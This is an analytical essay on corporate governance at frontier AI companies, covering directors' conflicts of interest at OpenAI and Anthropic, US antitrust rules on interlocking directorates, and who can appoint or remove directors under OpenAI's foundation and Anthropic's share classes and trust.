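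The conflict already existed, because Tesla had hired Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI researcher, in June 2017. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports OpenAI's claim that Musk had tried to make OpenAI part of Tesla, which he called "the only path" that could hope to rival Google. OpenAI published his email while he was suing it, so it had good reason to choose the most damaging one, but Musk did write it. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer also questioned Zilis about emails in which Musk considered poaching several OpenAI employees. The remedy was also weaker than it looked, because an adviser can learn a lot without a board seat.

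Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, was a conflict that required keeping him off OpenAI's board. Anthropic competes with OpenAI on nearly everything OpenAI's board decides, and nobody can check what a married couple discuss at home. Loeber reports that Karnofsky resigned over the potential conflict but could find no exact date or announcement. The resignation came late. Amodei had left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, so for some months an OpenAI director was married to the president of a new competitor. In 2025 Karnofsky went to work at Anthropic himself.

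Hoffman said he left to avoid conflicts with his investments. He was a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, and Fan and Nguyen note that some of its companies may have used OpenAI's software. That conflict was fairly mild. A more serious one was his tie to Inflection AI, which he had helped start in 2022 and which was building its own chatbot. He also sat on the board of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. A commenter under Loeber's essay, citing the news site Semafor, claims that Altman forced him out. If so, Altman used a real conflict to remove a director who might have supported him later that year.

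Loeber thinks Altman's dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three directors who left in 2023 had stayed. The arithmetic doesn't quite support this, because the four directors who voted against Altman would still have been a majority on a board of seven. If two had stayed, those four would have been only half of a board of eight.

Zilis's case is mainly about disclosure. After Musk left the board in 2018, she sometimes told him and one of his employees what was happening at OpenAI. She asked him whether he wanted her to "stay close and friendly to keep information flowing", and by her account he did. She joined the board in 2020 at Altman's invitation. In 2021 she had twins with Musk and agreed to keep his paternity confidential. She told Altman and Brockman only in July 2022, after a media outlet told her it was about to publish the story.

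The board decided she could stay. She testified that she did not discuss her work at OpenAI with Musk once she was a director, and she may well have been telling the truth. But her colleagues had to take her word for it, and they should have had the chance to decide months earlier. She resigned in March 2023, the month Musk incorporated xAI. The commenter connects her departure to his growing public criticism of OpenAI rather than to the children, and that explanation fits the timing better.

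D'Angelo stayed on the board, although his conflict was more direct than some that led others to leave. His app, Poe, lets people use chatbots from OpenAI and its rivals, so it is both a customer of OpenAI and a competitor of ChatGPT. Loeber argues that D'Angelo should have resigned when he began working on Poe. Fan and Nguyen also list Poe as a conflict, but acknowledge that D'Angelo considers it more a collaborator than a competitor. Poe might gain if ChatGPT did badly, but it would lose if OpenAI's models disappeared, so Poe is unlikely to be the reason he voted to dismiss Altman. Altman also wanted him on the next board. Recusing himself from decisions about ChatGPT's features and the prices OpenAI charges app makers would deal with most of the problem.

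Taylor told Fortune (2024) that Sierra was a customer of OpenAI and operated at "a slightly higher altitude", because it made products for businesses and did not try to build artificial general intelligence. He said he could recuse himself whenever the two might overlap. This was reasonable in February 2024, but OpenAI has since moved towards Sierra's business, for example by releasing tools in October 2025 for companies to build their own agents. Taylor's recusals also disrupt the board's work more than another director's would, because he is the chair, who usually decides what the board discusses and when.

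Kolter's company, Gray Swan, looks for ways to break the safeguards on AI models and sells protection against such attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used it for testing. Gray Swan doesn't compete with either company, but Kolter chairs the committee that judges whether OpenAI has tested its models enough. Gray Swan could profit if the committee demanded more of the tests Gray Swan sells, and it might lose OpenAI as a customer if he stopped a launch. It may also learn about weaknesses in the unreleased models of OpenAI's rivals, which he cannot share. Kolter should take no part in choosing testers or approving their contracts, and OpenAI should publish the contract terms.

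Even that remedy has a drawback. Because of Christiano's old link to METR, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, a very strict rule would make both of the board's AI safety researchers leave whenever the committee discussed who should test OpenAI's models. The lawyers, executives and security experts would then decide without them.

Fan and Nguyen apply an even broader test to Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They treat the directors' links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, as a possible conflict, partly because Open Philanthropy had ties to Anthropic. This test is too broad. Neither director would have gained from OpenAI's losses, and Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million. Open Philanthropy has funded so much AI safety research that a rule counting such distant links would exclude a large part of the field. Loeber has a better complaint,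 which is that two of the six directors shared an outside affiliation and similar views, so they might vote together. A board can solve that by choosing a wider mix of directors.

### Rules that outsiders cannot check

OpenAI announced in March 2024 that it had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, adopted new governance guidelines and created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors to report wrongdoing. The announcement did not include the policy's text. By then, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI quietly scrapped a promise to disclose key documents to the public*, the company had stopped making such documents public. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman that it understood OpenAI had created an audit committee to review directors' and officers' potential conflicts, including his, but had disclosed no details.

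A policy can work without being public, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone wrote down Taylor's promise, who decides when Sierra and OpenAI overlap, or how often he has recused himself. OpenAI could publish a list of each director's outside interests and the number of recusals each year without revealing business secrets.

Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in December 2023 to pre-empt potential conflicts of interest with RAND's work on public policy, according to an update that Anthropic added to its announcement of the trust. RAND is not a competitor, but it advises governments on how to regulate AI companies, and policymakers might have discounted that advice if he also helped to choose Anthropic's directors. Leaving was probably the right decision for RAND, but the trust lost one of its few members who knew a lot about the dangers of advanced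 AI.

### What strict screening costs

The main argument against a strict screen is that it excludes the people who know frontier AI best. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they pay their researchers partly in shares. Most people with direct experience of the models have therefore worked for one of these companies, owned part of one, or sold products or services to one. Testing firms need several developers as customers, and even university researchers often depend on the companies for access to models or computing power.

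An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Of 100 candidates willing to serve, 20 have safety expertise, 50 have governance maturity and 30 have a tie to a competitor. In the first version of the example, the three characteristics are independent. In the second, safety experts are more likely to have a tie. Of the 20 experts, 16 have one, compared with 14 of the other 80 candidates.

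| Candidates left after each filter | Independent | Expertise and ties go together |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 100 |
| Safety expertise | 20 | 20 |
| Governance maturity as well | 10 | 10 |
| No competitor tie either | 7 | 2 |

The same number of people have ties in both versions, but the strict screen leaves two suitable candidates instead of seven. Few boards need every director to have both skills, so the size of each group also matters. The number of safety experts without a tie falls from 14 to 4. If experience is unrelated to ties, the number of experienced candidates without one stays at 35. A strict screen applied equally to everyone would therefore fill the board mostly with executives.

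Milder remedies can make many of the experts eligible again. If half of the 16 experts with ties could resolve them by selling shares or waiting a year, the board could choose from 12 experts instead of 4, and about 6 of those 12 would also have governance experience.

A large advantage of strict rules is that nobody can apply them selectively. At OpenAI, Hoffman left the board over his investments, while D'Angelo stayed on and kept his chatbot business. A chief executive who can decide which conflicts are serious can remove opponents and keep friends. Letting outside directors or an independent lawyer decide, with written reasons, would reduce this danger while excluding fewer people than strict rules do.

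A lifetime ban on past ties would be especially wasteful. It would have forced Anthropic to reject Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell because of posts they left years ago at Facebook and Microsoft, which now train AI models.

### Evidence on shared investors and directors

Fan and Nguyen map the venture capital firms and large technology companies that have invested in several AI start-ups at once. Research on other industries suggests that sharing investors can help young companies as well as harm them.

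The best evidence of benefits from shared investors and directors comes from *Common Venture Capital Investors and Startup Growth* (Eldar and Grennan, 2024). Directors normally may not take a business opportunity that belongs to their company or pass it to another company. Starting with Delaware in 2000, several US states let companies waive this rule in advance, which made it safer for one investor to back competing start-ups. Eldar and Grennan compared start-ups before and after their states changed the law. After the change, investors put more money into companies in the same industry and placed the same directors on more boards. Start-ups in these portfolios raised more capital, failed less often and were more likely to be sold successfully or go public. Directors who sat on several boards seemed to account for most of the benefit, probably because they carried useful information between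 companies.

Investors with stakes in competing companies can also pass information from one to another. *Exposed* (Pahnke, McDonald, Wang and Hallen, 2015) examined start-ups that made devices for minimally invasive surgery and their venture capital investors over 22 years. Companies that shared an investor with a competitor innovated less, and the effect varied with the investor's opportunity and motive to leak information, though the study did not observe leaks directly. *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (Li, Liu and Taylor, 2023) found that investors with stakes in competing drug start-ups held back projects and withheld money at the one that was behind. This may save society the cost of duplicated research, but it is bad for the lagging company, whose directors are supposed to be loyal to it.

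Frontier AI companies probably have more in common with the companies in these studies that lost from ties to competitors than with those that gained. A small start-up can learn a lot from a director who knows its industry, and it has few secrets worth stealing. But OpenAI and Anthropic already have plenty of advisers, and a leaked training method could save a rival months of work. Safety information is an exception. If a director of one company learned that a common test misses dangerous behaviour, everyone would benefit from the other companies knowing too. Companies can share such findings through published reports or a joint body, without giving one person a seat on two boards.

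## What the law says about directors shared by competitors

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law from 1914, usually bars one person, or representatives of one firm, from serving as directors or officers of two large competitors. This arrangement is called an interlock. Holding both positions is itself the violation, so nobody has to prove that the shared director leaked a secret or weakened competition, and recusal doesn't make the arrangement legal. The European Union has no such ban, according to Competition Policy International's *Antitrust Chronicle* (2023).

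### Five questions in order

The statute's wording, in the U.S. Code's *Interlocking directorates and officers* (2024), amounts to five questions:

1. Is the same person, or a representative of the same firm, a director or officer of both companies? Officers count only if the board chose them.
2. Are both companies corporations engaged in commerce, and neither of them a bank?
3. Do they compete, so that an agreement between them to stop competing would break antitrust law?
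4. Does each have capital, surplus and undivided profits (roughly its net worth) above the current threshold?
5. Are their competing sales too large for any of the three exceptions?

The interlock is illegal if every answer is yes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department enforce the rule, and the FTC adjusts the dollar amounts each year in line with the economy. For 2026, the FTC set the size threshold at $54,402,000. The new amounts took effect on 16 January, according to the law firm Cadwalader's *FTC Announces 2026 Thresholds for Merger Control Filings under HSR Act* (2026).

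The exceptions depend on each company's competing sales, meaning its revenue in its last financial year from products that competed with the other company's. An interlock is legal if either company's competing sales are below $5,440,200, or below 2 per cent of that company's total sales. It is also legal if each company's competing sales are below 4 per cent of its total sales.

Suppose a laboratory sells $10 billion of AI services a year, $8 billion of which competes with a technology conglomerate. The conglomerate has total sales of $300 billion, $5 billion of which competes with the laboratory. Because competing sales are only 1.7 per cent of the conglomerate's total, one person may sit on both boards. The next year, the conglomerate's competing sales rise to $9 billion, or 3 per cent of an unchanged total. The 2 per cent exception no longer applies, and the 4 per cent exception doesn't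 apply either, because the laboratory's own share is 80 per cent. The shared director must give up one seat, but has a year to do so because they were eligible when appointed.

These exceptions suit AI badly. A laboratory's most dangerous rival may be a small division of a very large company, as in the first year of the example, or a new company with billions in funding and no products on sale. Section 8 would allow a shared director in both cases. It also measures competition only by sales, although AI companies compete just as hard for researchers and computing power. A board that wants to protect its secrets therefore needs its own, stricter rule.

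Because Section 8 covers officers, it could apply to Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI and runs Sierra. If OpenAI had total sales of $20 billion, it could sell almost $400 million of customer-service agents in competition with Sierra and still qualify for the 2 per cent exception. Adam D'Angelo's position is harder to judge, because the OpenAI product that his chatbot app, Poe, most resembles is ChatGPT, the company's main one. His position would depend on whether Poe is a competitor, which he disputes, and on the accounts of Quora, a private company.

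### What the wording leaves open

**Charities and limited liability companies.** Section 8 applies to "corporations". Until October 2025, OpenAI's directors sat on the board of a nonprofit corporation, and limited liability companies under it sold the products. A lawyer could argue that Section 8, read literally, did not apply, because the charity sold almost nothing and the companies with the sales were not corporations. The reorganisation removed most of this doubt at OpenAI, because OpenAI Group is a corporation, as Anthropic is. The question remains open for any laboratory organised as a limited liability company.

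The FTC can also challenge interlocks under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition. Cadwalader notes that the commission has interpreted Section 5 to cover interlocks outside the literal wording of the Clayton Act. This approach is weaker against a charity because the FTC Act generally doesn't apply to nonprofits. It also has less political support.

Section 8 does not mention board observers, though they can leak a company's secrets as easily as directors can. The Justice Department and the FTC argued in January 2025 that an observer may count as a director "in certain circumstances". Their main example was a company that uses an observer to get into meetings its own directors could not legally attend. The law firm Cadwalader somewhat overstates the agencies' position when it says they treat observers the same as directors.

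The agencies seem right about leaks, but their critics have a fair point about the wording of the law. Congress added officers to Section 8 in 1990 and could have added observers, but did not. Three lawyers writing in the *Antitrust Chronicle* had already asked whether the agencies were driving a century-old statute "past its limits".

**Investment funds.** The agencies say a venture capital firm can break the law if two of its partners sit on the boards of competing laboratories as the firm's deputies, even if neither partner sits on both. Courts have to decide from the facts whether a partner serves on behalf of the firm or only for himself. In December 2024, after the Justice Department looked into its position, the Chinese technology company Tencent removed two directors from the board of Epic Games and gave up its right to appoint directors or observers there on its own. If courts widely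 accept the agencies' theory, start-ups could lose the kind of shared directors who seemed to help them in Eldar and Grennan's study.

A fund that owns shares in both laboratories but has nobody on either board does not create an interlock, though it may still receive confidential information under its investment contract. OpenAI addressed this risk in its October 2024 funding round. Sam Altman said in a sworn declaration that OpenAI had told certain investors they would lose access to its confidential information if they made non-passive investments in competitors. He denied that OpenAI had forbidden anyone to invest in competitors. A contract like this can cover ties that Section 8 does not, but the company has to enforce it.

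### Musk's claims about Hoffman and Templeton

Elon Musk's lawsuit gave a court the chance to settle some of these questions for AI companies. In November 2024 he added claims that two people had linked the boards of OpenAI and Microsoft. Reid Hoffman was a voting director of both companies until he left OpenAI's board in March 2023. Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft vice president, was a non-voting observer at OpenAI from November 2023 to July 2024. Musk asked the court to bar such interlocks and to stop the companies from using confidential information they had gained through them.

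Meyer (2023) reported in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* that Microsoft had wanted a place on OpenAI's board after the crisis of November 2023. He thought the settlement had spared Microsoft trouble with antitrust regulators. But Microsoft gave up its observer seat eight months later, which Musk, in his complaint, attributed to regulators' interest in the arrangement. Microsoft said it left because OpenAI's new board had made enough progress, and both explanations may be true. According to press reports that month, Apple would not take an observer seat either, though it had been expected to get one after agreeing to put ChatGPT on its devices. OpenAI planned regular meetings with its partners and investors instead. Partners can still learn a good deal at such meetings, but they don't hear the directors' deliberations.

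The U.S. Department of Justice and FTC explained how they interpret the law in *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025), a filing in a lawsuit between other parties. They took no position on what Hoffman or Templeton had done, but argued that a resignation does not by itself end a claim, because the company might create another interlock and may still hold secrets it learned through the first. They relied on a 1981 appeals court ruling that let a case continue even though the shared director had resigned and sworn to avoid such positions in future.

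All the FTC's commissioners supported the filing, but the two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, would have left out the argument about Section 5 (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Ferguson became the FTC's chair later that month. The agency is therefore more likely to pursue observers under the Clayton Act than to use Section 5 against interlocks the Clayton Act doesn't cover.

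At a hearing in February 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said she had "significant concerns" about the two Microsoft-linked people, Fortune (2025) reported. A month later, she rejected the claim because of its timing, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Musk had filed this case in August 2024, within a month of Templeton's departure, but his original complaint did not mention Section 8. By the time he added the claim, the more recent of the two alleged interlocks had been over for four months.

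The judge distinguished between a director who resigns after a lawsuit begins and one who left before it. If the director resigns during the lawsuit, the court can continue, because otherwise the defendant could resign, wait for the dismissal and come back. If the director had already left, the plaintiff must show a present injury or a real threat of another interlock. Musk's lawyers offered interviews in which Hoffman seemed unhappy about leaving OpenAI, but the judge found that insufficient. She did not discuss the agencies' point about secrets a company might still hold. She dismissed the Section 8 claim for lack of standing, so it played no part in the 2026 trial, which Musk lost on other claims.

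The order therefore doesn't settle whether either arrangement was legal. Musk might well have lost on that question too. Microsoft reported about $198 billion in sales for the year to June 2022, the last full financial year before Hoffman left OpenAI, and two per cent of that is nearly $4 billion. Microsoft is very unlikely to have sold that much in competition with OpenAI, which had not yet released ChatGPT, unless a court also counted much of Microsoft's search or cloud business. The two per cent exception probably also covered most or all of Templeton's time as an observer. Microsoft's AI sales have grown enormously since then, so the same arrangement would be much riskier today.

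A private plaintiff has to sue while the interlock still exists, so a company can keep a legally doubtful director for years and escape such a suit if the director leaves before anyone files. Even a successful case usually ends with an order to give up a seat, not a fine, so the threat of a suit may not deter companies much.

Bloomberg Government's *Clayton Act Scrutiny’s Rise Calls for Board Interlock Review* (2025) described the agencies' filing in Musk's case as a sign of heightened scrutiny for companies of all sizes. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2026) predicted that enforcement would stay elevated. Law firms sell advice on these rules, which may bias their forecasts, so the agencies' own record is better evidence. In the few years up to January 2025, they ended or prevented interlocks involving at least two dozen companies. Most of that happened under the Biden administration, though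 Ferguson's support for the filing suggests that his party doesn't object to the basic policy.

### Independence and loyalty

Stock-exchange rules address a different problem, directors who are too close to the company to supervise its managers. Under the rules of Nasdaq, the exchange Anthropic chose for its shares, a director is not independent if he or she has worked for the company within the past three years. The same is true of a director who received more than $120,000 from the company in any twelve months of that period, not counting board fees and a few other exceptions. A director who runs a supplier with $50 million in annual sales would also not be independent if Anthropic paid the supplier $3 million, because that is more than 5 per cent of its sales.

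A director with $10 million of shares in Alphabet, one of Anthropic's main rivals, would pass all of these fixed tests. Nasdaq also asks the board to consider whether any other relationship would interfere with a director's judgement, and a careful board could decide that the Alphabet shares make the director not independent. But the board makes that decision itself, and it may have recruited the director.

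The duty of loyalty covers directors' ties to competitors. Anthropic says its directors are protected from liability when they make informed, disinterested decisions that balance the interests they must consider, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026). A director who stands to profit from a rival's success may not count as disinterested and could lose that protection.

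Proving disloyalty is difficult when the vote concerns safety. CNA reports that OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation requires its directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' interests, on safety and security. A director with a large stake in a rival could vote to delay a model and give the same reasons as an honest colleague. A court would have trouble telling the two apart, so requiring the director to sell the shares beforehand is much safer.

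The duty of loyalty also bars directors from taking the company's business opportunities. The classic case is *Guth v. Loft* (Delaware Supreme Court, 1939). Charles Guth, the president of Loft, a sweets and soft-drinks company, had acquired the Pepsi-Cola business for himself, partly with Loft's money and staff. The court made him hand it over to Loft. A modern equivalent would be an AI lab's director learning that a promising chip company was for sale and buying it for a rival.

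A Delaware company can waive this protection in advance, in its charter or by a board decision, for specified kinds of opportunity. With a broad enough waiver, an investor on a laboratory's board who heard about the chip company through his own firm could take the deal to a competitor without offering it to the laboratory first. The waiver wouldn't allow him to leak the laboratory's plans or vote against its interests to help the competitor, and it would be no defence under Section 8.

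## Deciding who appoints and removes the directors

Directors who pass every legal test of independence can still lose their seats over a serious disagreement if the people they oversee can arrange their removal. In 2023, Sam Altman wanted Helen Toner off OpenAI's board after she published a paper he disliked, but he had to lobby other directors because he could not remove her himself. A founder with most of the votes can remove a director without lobbying anyone. A company that spends months choosing a safety researcher or a former bank chief for its board should therefore think just as hard about who can remove that person.

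The power to appoint directors matters even if no director is ever removed. TheWrap pointed out in 2023 that Anthropic's directors owe duties to shareholders but won't easily forget who nominated them and why.

### OpenAI's two boards

The OpenAI Foundation alone appoints and replaces the directors of OpenAI Group, the business it controls, so no investor, including Microsoft, elects any of them. The weakness is that the two boards share nearly all their members, and Bret Taylor chairs both. Suppose, for illustration, that the Foundation has ten directors, eight of whom also sit on the Group's board, and that removing a Group director takes six votes. The two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board would need four more votes, all from people who serve with that director on the Group's board and may have voted the same way on the decision at issue. If the whole Group board had made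 a bad decision, those eight would be voting on their own removal.

OpenAI made commitments about the membership of its boards to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the charity and had spent a year reviewing the reorganisation. Under California's memorandum of understanding with the company, Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, stayed on the Foundation's board and off the Group's, but could attend the Group's board meetings as an observer. OpenAI reportedly also agreed to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who sit only on the Foundation's board by 28 October 2026, a year after the reorganisation closed.

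OpenAI seems to have met it seven weeks early, when Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board on 9 September. He too is only an observer at the Group. At the time of the reorganisation, OpenAI described all its directors except Altman as independent. That would satisfy any ordinary rule requiring an independent majority, but ordinary tests of independence do not count a seat on both boards against a director, which is the main problem here. When the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano, it mentioned its commitments to the attorneys general and credited the two officials with strengthening its governance, but it did not list the terms or report its progress on each. A short yearly statement from OpenAI or either attorney general would let outsiders check whether OpenAI is meeting them.

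Two separate directors are better than one because each can second the other's motions, but they are still far too few to win a vote. An odd side effect of the arrangement is that the two AI safety researchers are the directors without a vote at the Group. This gives them some distance from the business but no say in its budget, contracts or choice of chief executive.

Their own seats are also not especially safe. The Foundation has no shareholders, and its directors choose their successors. In 2023 a majority of the directors could remove a colleague, as four of them removed Altman. If that is still the rule, directors who also sit on the Group's board could vote Kolter or Christiano off the Foundation's board. The attorneys general could object, and could sue if they thought the directors had betrayed the charity's purpose, but they do not vote on who the directors are.

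### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic divides the power to choose directors between its Long-Term Benefit Trust and its founders. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that its share offering had closed, so the arrangement described in its prospectus is now in force. It depends on five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes on directors | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
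| T | The trust, which has one share | Elects and removes the Class T directors, who are a majority | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company the seven co-founders own, which has one share | 50.1 per cent of the vote on all other directors | None |
| A | Public investors, the founders and other shareholders | The remaining 49.9 per cent | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
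| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes only on certain limited matters | None |

The founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, with one vote for each founder still at the company, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Dario and Daniela Amodei therefore need two of the other five to agree with them. Once four founders agree, public investors cannot outvote them, even at full turnout. The founders' total share of the vote is higher than 50.1 per cent because they also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares between them, a figure that includes some options.

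#### Who fills the seven seats

Published accounts disagree about how many of the board's seven seats the trust fills. Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, based on a draft of the prospectus, reports that the trust fills four and that the Class F and Class A shareholders elect the other three directors, who are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and a person who had not yet been named. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) also gives the trust four seats, but La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* gives it only three outright. In that account, the trust nominates the seventh director, but appointing or removing this person requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

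The filing largely reconciles these accounts. Anthropic states on its cover that the Class T directors will make up a majority of the authorised seats, which means at least four on a board of seven. It adds that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove them, which leaves room for an exception. Most likely, there are four Class T seats, and the trust controls three of them freely and shares control of the fourth with the nominating committee. Most summaries leave out this shared control, but it determines whether the trust can outvote the founders' directors without their help.

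The condition is stricter because Daniela Amodei, a founder, sits on the committee that can block the trust's fourth choice. Nasdaq allows her to sit on it because Anthropic is a "controlled company", meaning that a single holder or group has most of the votes for directors. The Standard attributes that status to the trust's power over the board, so the trust's majority helped make her membership possible.

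The trust very probably elected Chris Liddell, judging by the division of seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists both Amodeis in seats that common shareholders filled before the offering, and Yasmin Razavi in one that preferred shareholders filled. The other four seats belonged to the trust.

### A vote on one director

Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a new model and the trustees want three more months of testing. One Class T director sides with the managers. The trustees want to replace that director, but the founders don't.

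If the director holds one of the three unconditional seats, the trustees can agree among themselves to remove the director, using the trust's single share, and then elect someone new. The founders' 50.1 per cent doesn't count because Class F shares have no vote on Class T directors. Replacing the director may still not delay the model, because the three directors whom the founders effectively choose need only one more vote for a majority, and the director in the conditional seat could supply it.

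If the director holds the conditional seat, the nominating committee can block the removal by refusing its consent. Even if the trust replaced its three other directors with people who favour delay, it would still lose the vote four to three.

Only the trust can nominate someone for that seat, so the committee cannot install its own candidate. When a conditional director resigns, the two sides might fail to agree on a replacement and leave the seat empty. A board of six could then split three to three. Before the offering, Anthropic's charter let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest, according to loops. If Anthropic kept that rule, an empty seat favours the founders, who could keep it empty by withholding consent. The board has already had a long vacancy. On 7 October the trust had still not replaced Jay Kreps, who had left in May.

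The trust might more easily win a vote to dismiss Dario Amodei if he and his sister both withdrew because of their conflict of interest. Five directors would remain, and Delaware's usual rule requires only a majority of those present, so the trust's three directors could dismiss him on their own. Anthropic's bylaws might require more votes than that. If the Amodeis stayed in the room, the three would again need a fourth vote.

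This assumes that the trustees, who do not handle everyday business, know about the disagreement and act in time. According to loops, Anthropic has to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, presumably so that the trust can respond through its directors. Replacing a director because of one vote on one release would take considerable courage, and the new director would need time to read the evidence.

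### How the trustees can lose their power

The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms. This protects them from investors, but a trustee who falls out with the others could lose the seat within a year. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees, which gave the company a large influence over who would choose later ones. As of 7 October 2026, neither the trust's governing agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public. The voting agreement, loops suspects, might oblige the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

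Founders and shareholders can also abolish the trust, but according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), this requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Each founder can therefore veto abolition, which gives the trust real protection. In 2023, Anthropic said that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and it did not mention a veto for each founder.

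It is less clear whose votes make up the majority. If the Class F share counted in the usual way, the founders would have 50.1 per cent of the votes and could decide the outcome alone. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, writes that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees". Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School also told NPR that founders and employees could ally to neutralise the trustees' rights, perhaps over whether to hold back a powerful model for a couple of months of extra tests. The employees' votes probably come from the Class E shares, which exist for limited matters of this kind.

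Whether the employees would side with the founders depends on why the trust had intervened. Many joined Anthropic because of its concern for safety, and some would therefore support a delay. But NPR estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold a combined $232 billion in equity, and that each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion. Most existing shareholders cannot sell for up to 180 days after the listing, and the founders cannot sell for up to a year, though The Tech Portal reports that other employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day. If the trustees delay an important model during those months, the share price will fall while employees and founders are unable to sell most of their shares. At OpenAI in 2023, the risk of losing a planned share sale may have been one reason staff wanted Altman back.

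The trustees know all this, so the possibility of abolition can restrain them even if nobody mentions it. They might ask for two weeks of tests, which they expect to get, rather than demand three months and start a fight over the trust's existence.

### Companies with one controlling founder

Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX, which owns xAI, can each replace directors who oppose them, whereas Reuters notes that Anthropic's plan spreads power among seven people. Dario Amodei has to persuade three co-founders before he can use the Class F share as he wants, and even then he cannot remove the directors in the trust's three unconditional seats. These limits are a much stronger check than any that outside directors at Meta or SpaceX can rely on. They might not be strong in practice, because the seven founders left OpenAI as a group and have stayed together for more than five years,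 and people who nearly always agree do less to constrain one another.

### Should anyone be able to overrule them?

Companies insulate directors because ordinary shareholders can vote out a board that gives up profit for safety. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the legal scholar John Morley and the lawyers David Berger and Amy Simmerman, presents the trust as an attempt to adapt corporate governance to a technology that must develop safely. All three acknowledge that they were Anthropic's outside counsel on the trust, and Berger and Simmerman's firm also worked on the company's share offering. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* similarly says the trustees are kept free of any financial interest because they have to balance the public's interests against those of shareholders.

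Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Musk's purchase of Twitter to illustrate the problem. Musk offered far more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth, so in Gadinis's view their duties to shareholders obliged them to sell, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum. The directors of a public benefit corporation could also have weighed the public's interest, but they would still have needed some protection from shareholders who wanted the money. Anthropic's share classes provide that protection.

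Investors sometimes want more caution, though. Reuters reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who had raised the subject at its annual meetings. Zuckerberg's votes protected Meta from those investors. Anthropic's founders could defeat a shareholder proposal for more safety just as easily.

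The bluntest complaint about accountability comes from the columnist Michael Hiltzik, who writes in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that public shareholders will have "zero voice" and must trust the seven founders to do the right thing. That is close to true for electing directors, since shareholders with 49.9 per cent of the vote cannot outvote those with 50.1 per cent. However, Delaware law lets a holder of $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation sue directors for failing to weigh the public purpose, although such a suit would be hard to win if the directors had considered that purpose and decided in good faith. The general public has no such right, even if a bad decision harms it.

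A trust that selects its own members may also end up with people who think alike. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, warned in the same La Nación report about "echo chambers" in Silicon Valley whose members sincerely believe their work benefits humanity and might not ask the right questions about how to measure that benefit. Most of the present trustees come from outside the technology industry, which reduces this danger, but the published rules don't require that of their successors.

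Other critics worry instead that the trust will give way when it matters. Before the offering, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The prospectus partly answers this, since the trust can replace three directors even if every shareholder objects. Gadinis thinks the trust can do little beyond that. He says it cannot make everyday decisions for the directors or managers. If it disagrees with them, it has to go through the effort of removing directors, and because of the conditional seat it "may not be able to remove a majority".

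These criticisms are compatible, because the power to abolish the trust is a way of holding the trustees to account. Some such power is sensible, since trustees can be foolish or captured and nobody could otherwise correct them. But Anthropic gave it to the people whose decisions the trust is supposed to check. OpenAI's structure is better in this one respect, because the attorneys general can take a charity's directors to court and have no shares in the company. Anthropic could get some of the same benefit by requiring a court, or shareholders who are neither founders nor employees, to approve any decision to abolish the trust. Those shareholders would also have financial motives, but they would not be ruling on a challenge to their own management.

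A listed company has to answer questions from investors and regulators, and Gadinis thinks the incentive to be open could be as powerful as Anthropic's other safeguards. That would help most with a dispute that became public. If the trustees backed down in private, outsiders might never learn about the dispute.

The balance will change as the founders leave. Once most of them have gone and the Class F share no longer exists, the board will divide into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, so nobody could replace all the directors at one annual election. Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share passing to someone not committed to its mission, and the directors would still have to follow the rules on its public purpose if that happened. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the Class F share is gone. The trustees would then have little reason to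 fear the founders, and the complaint that they answer to nobody would be much harder to dismiss.

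## Giving the board's safety committee information and authority

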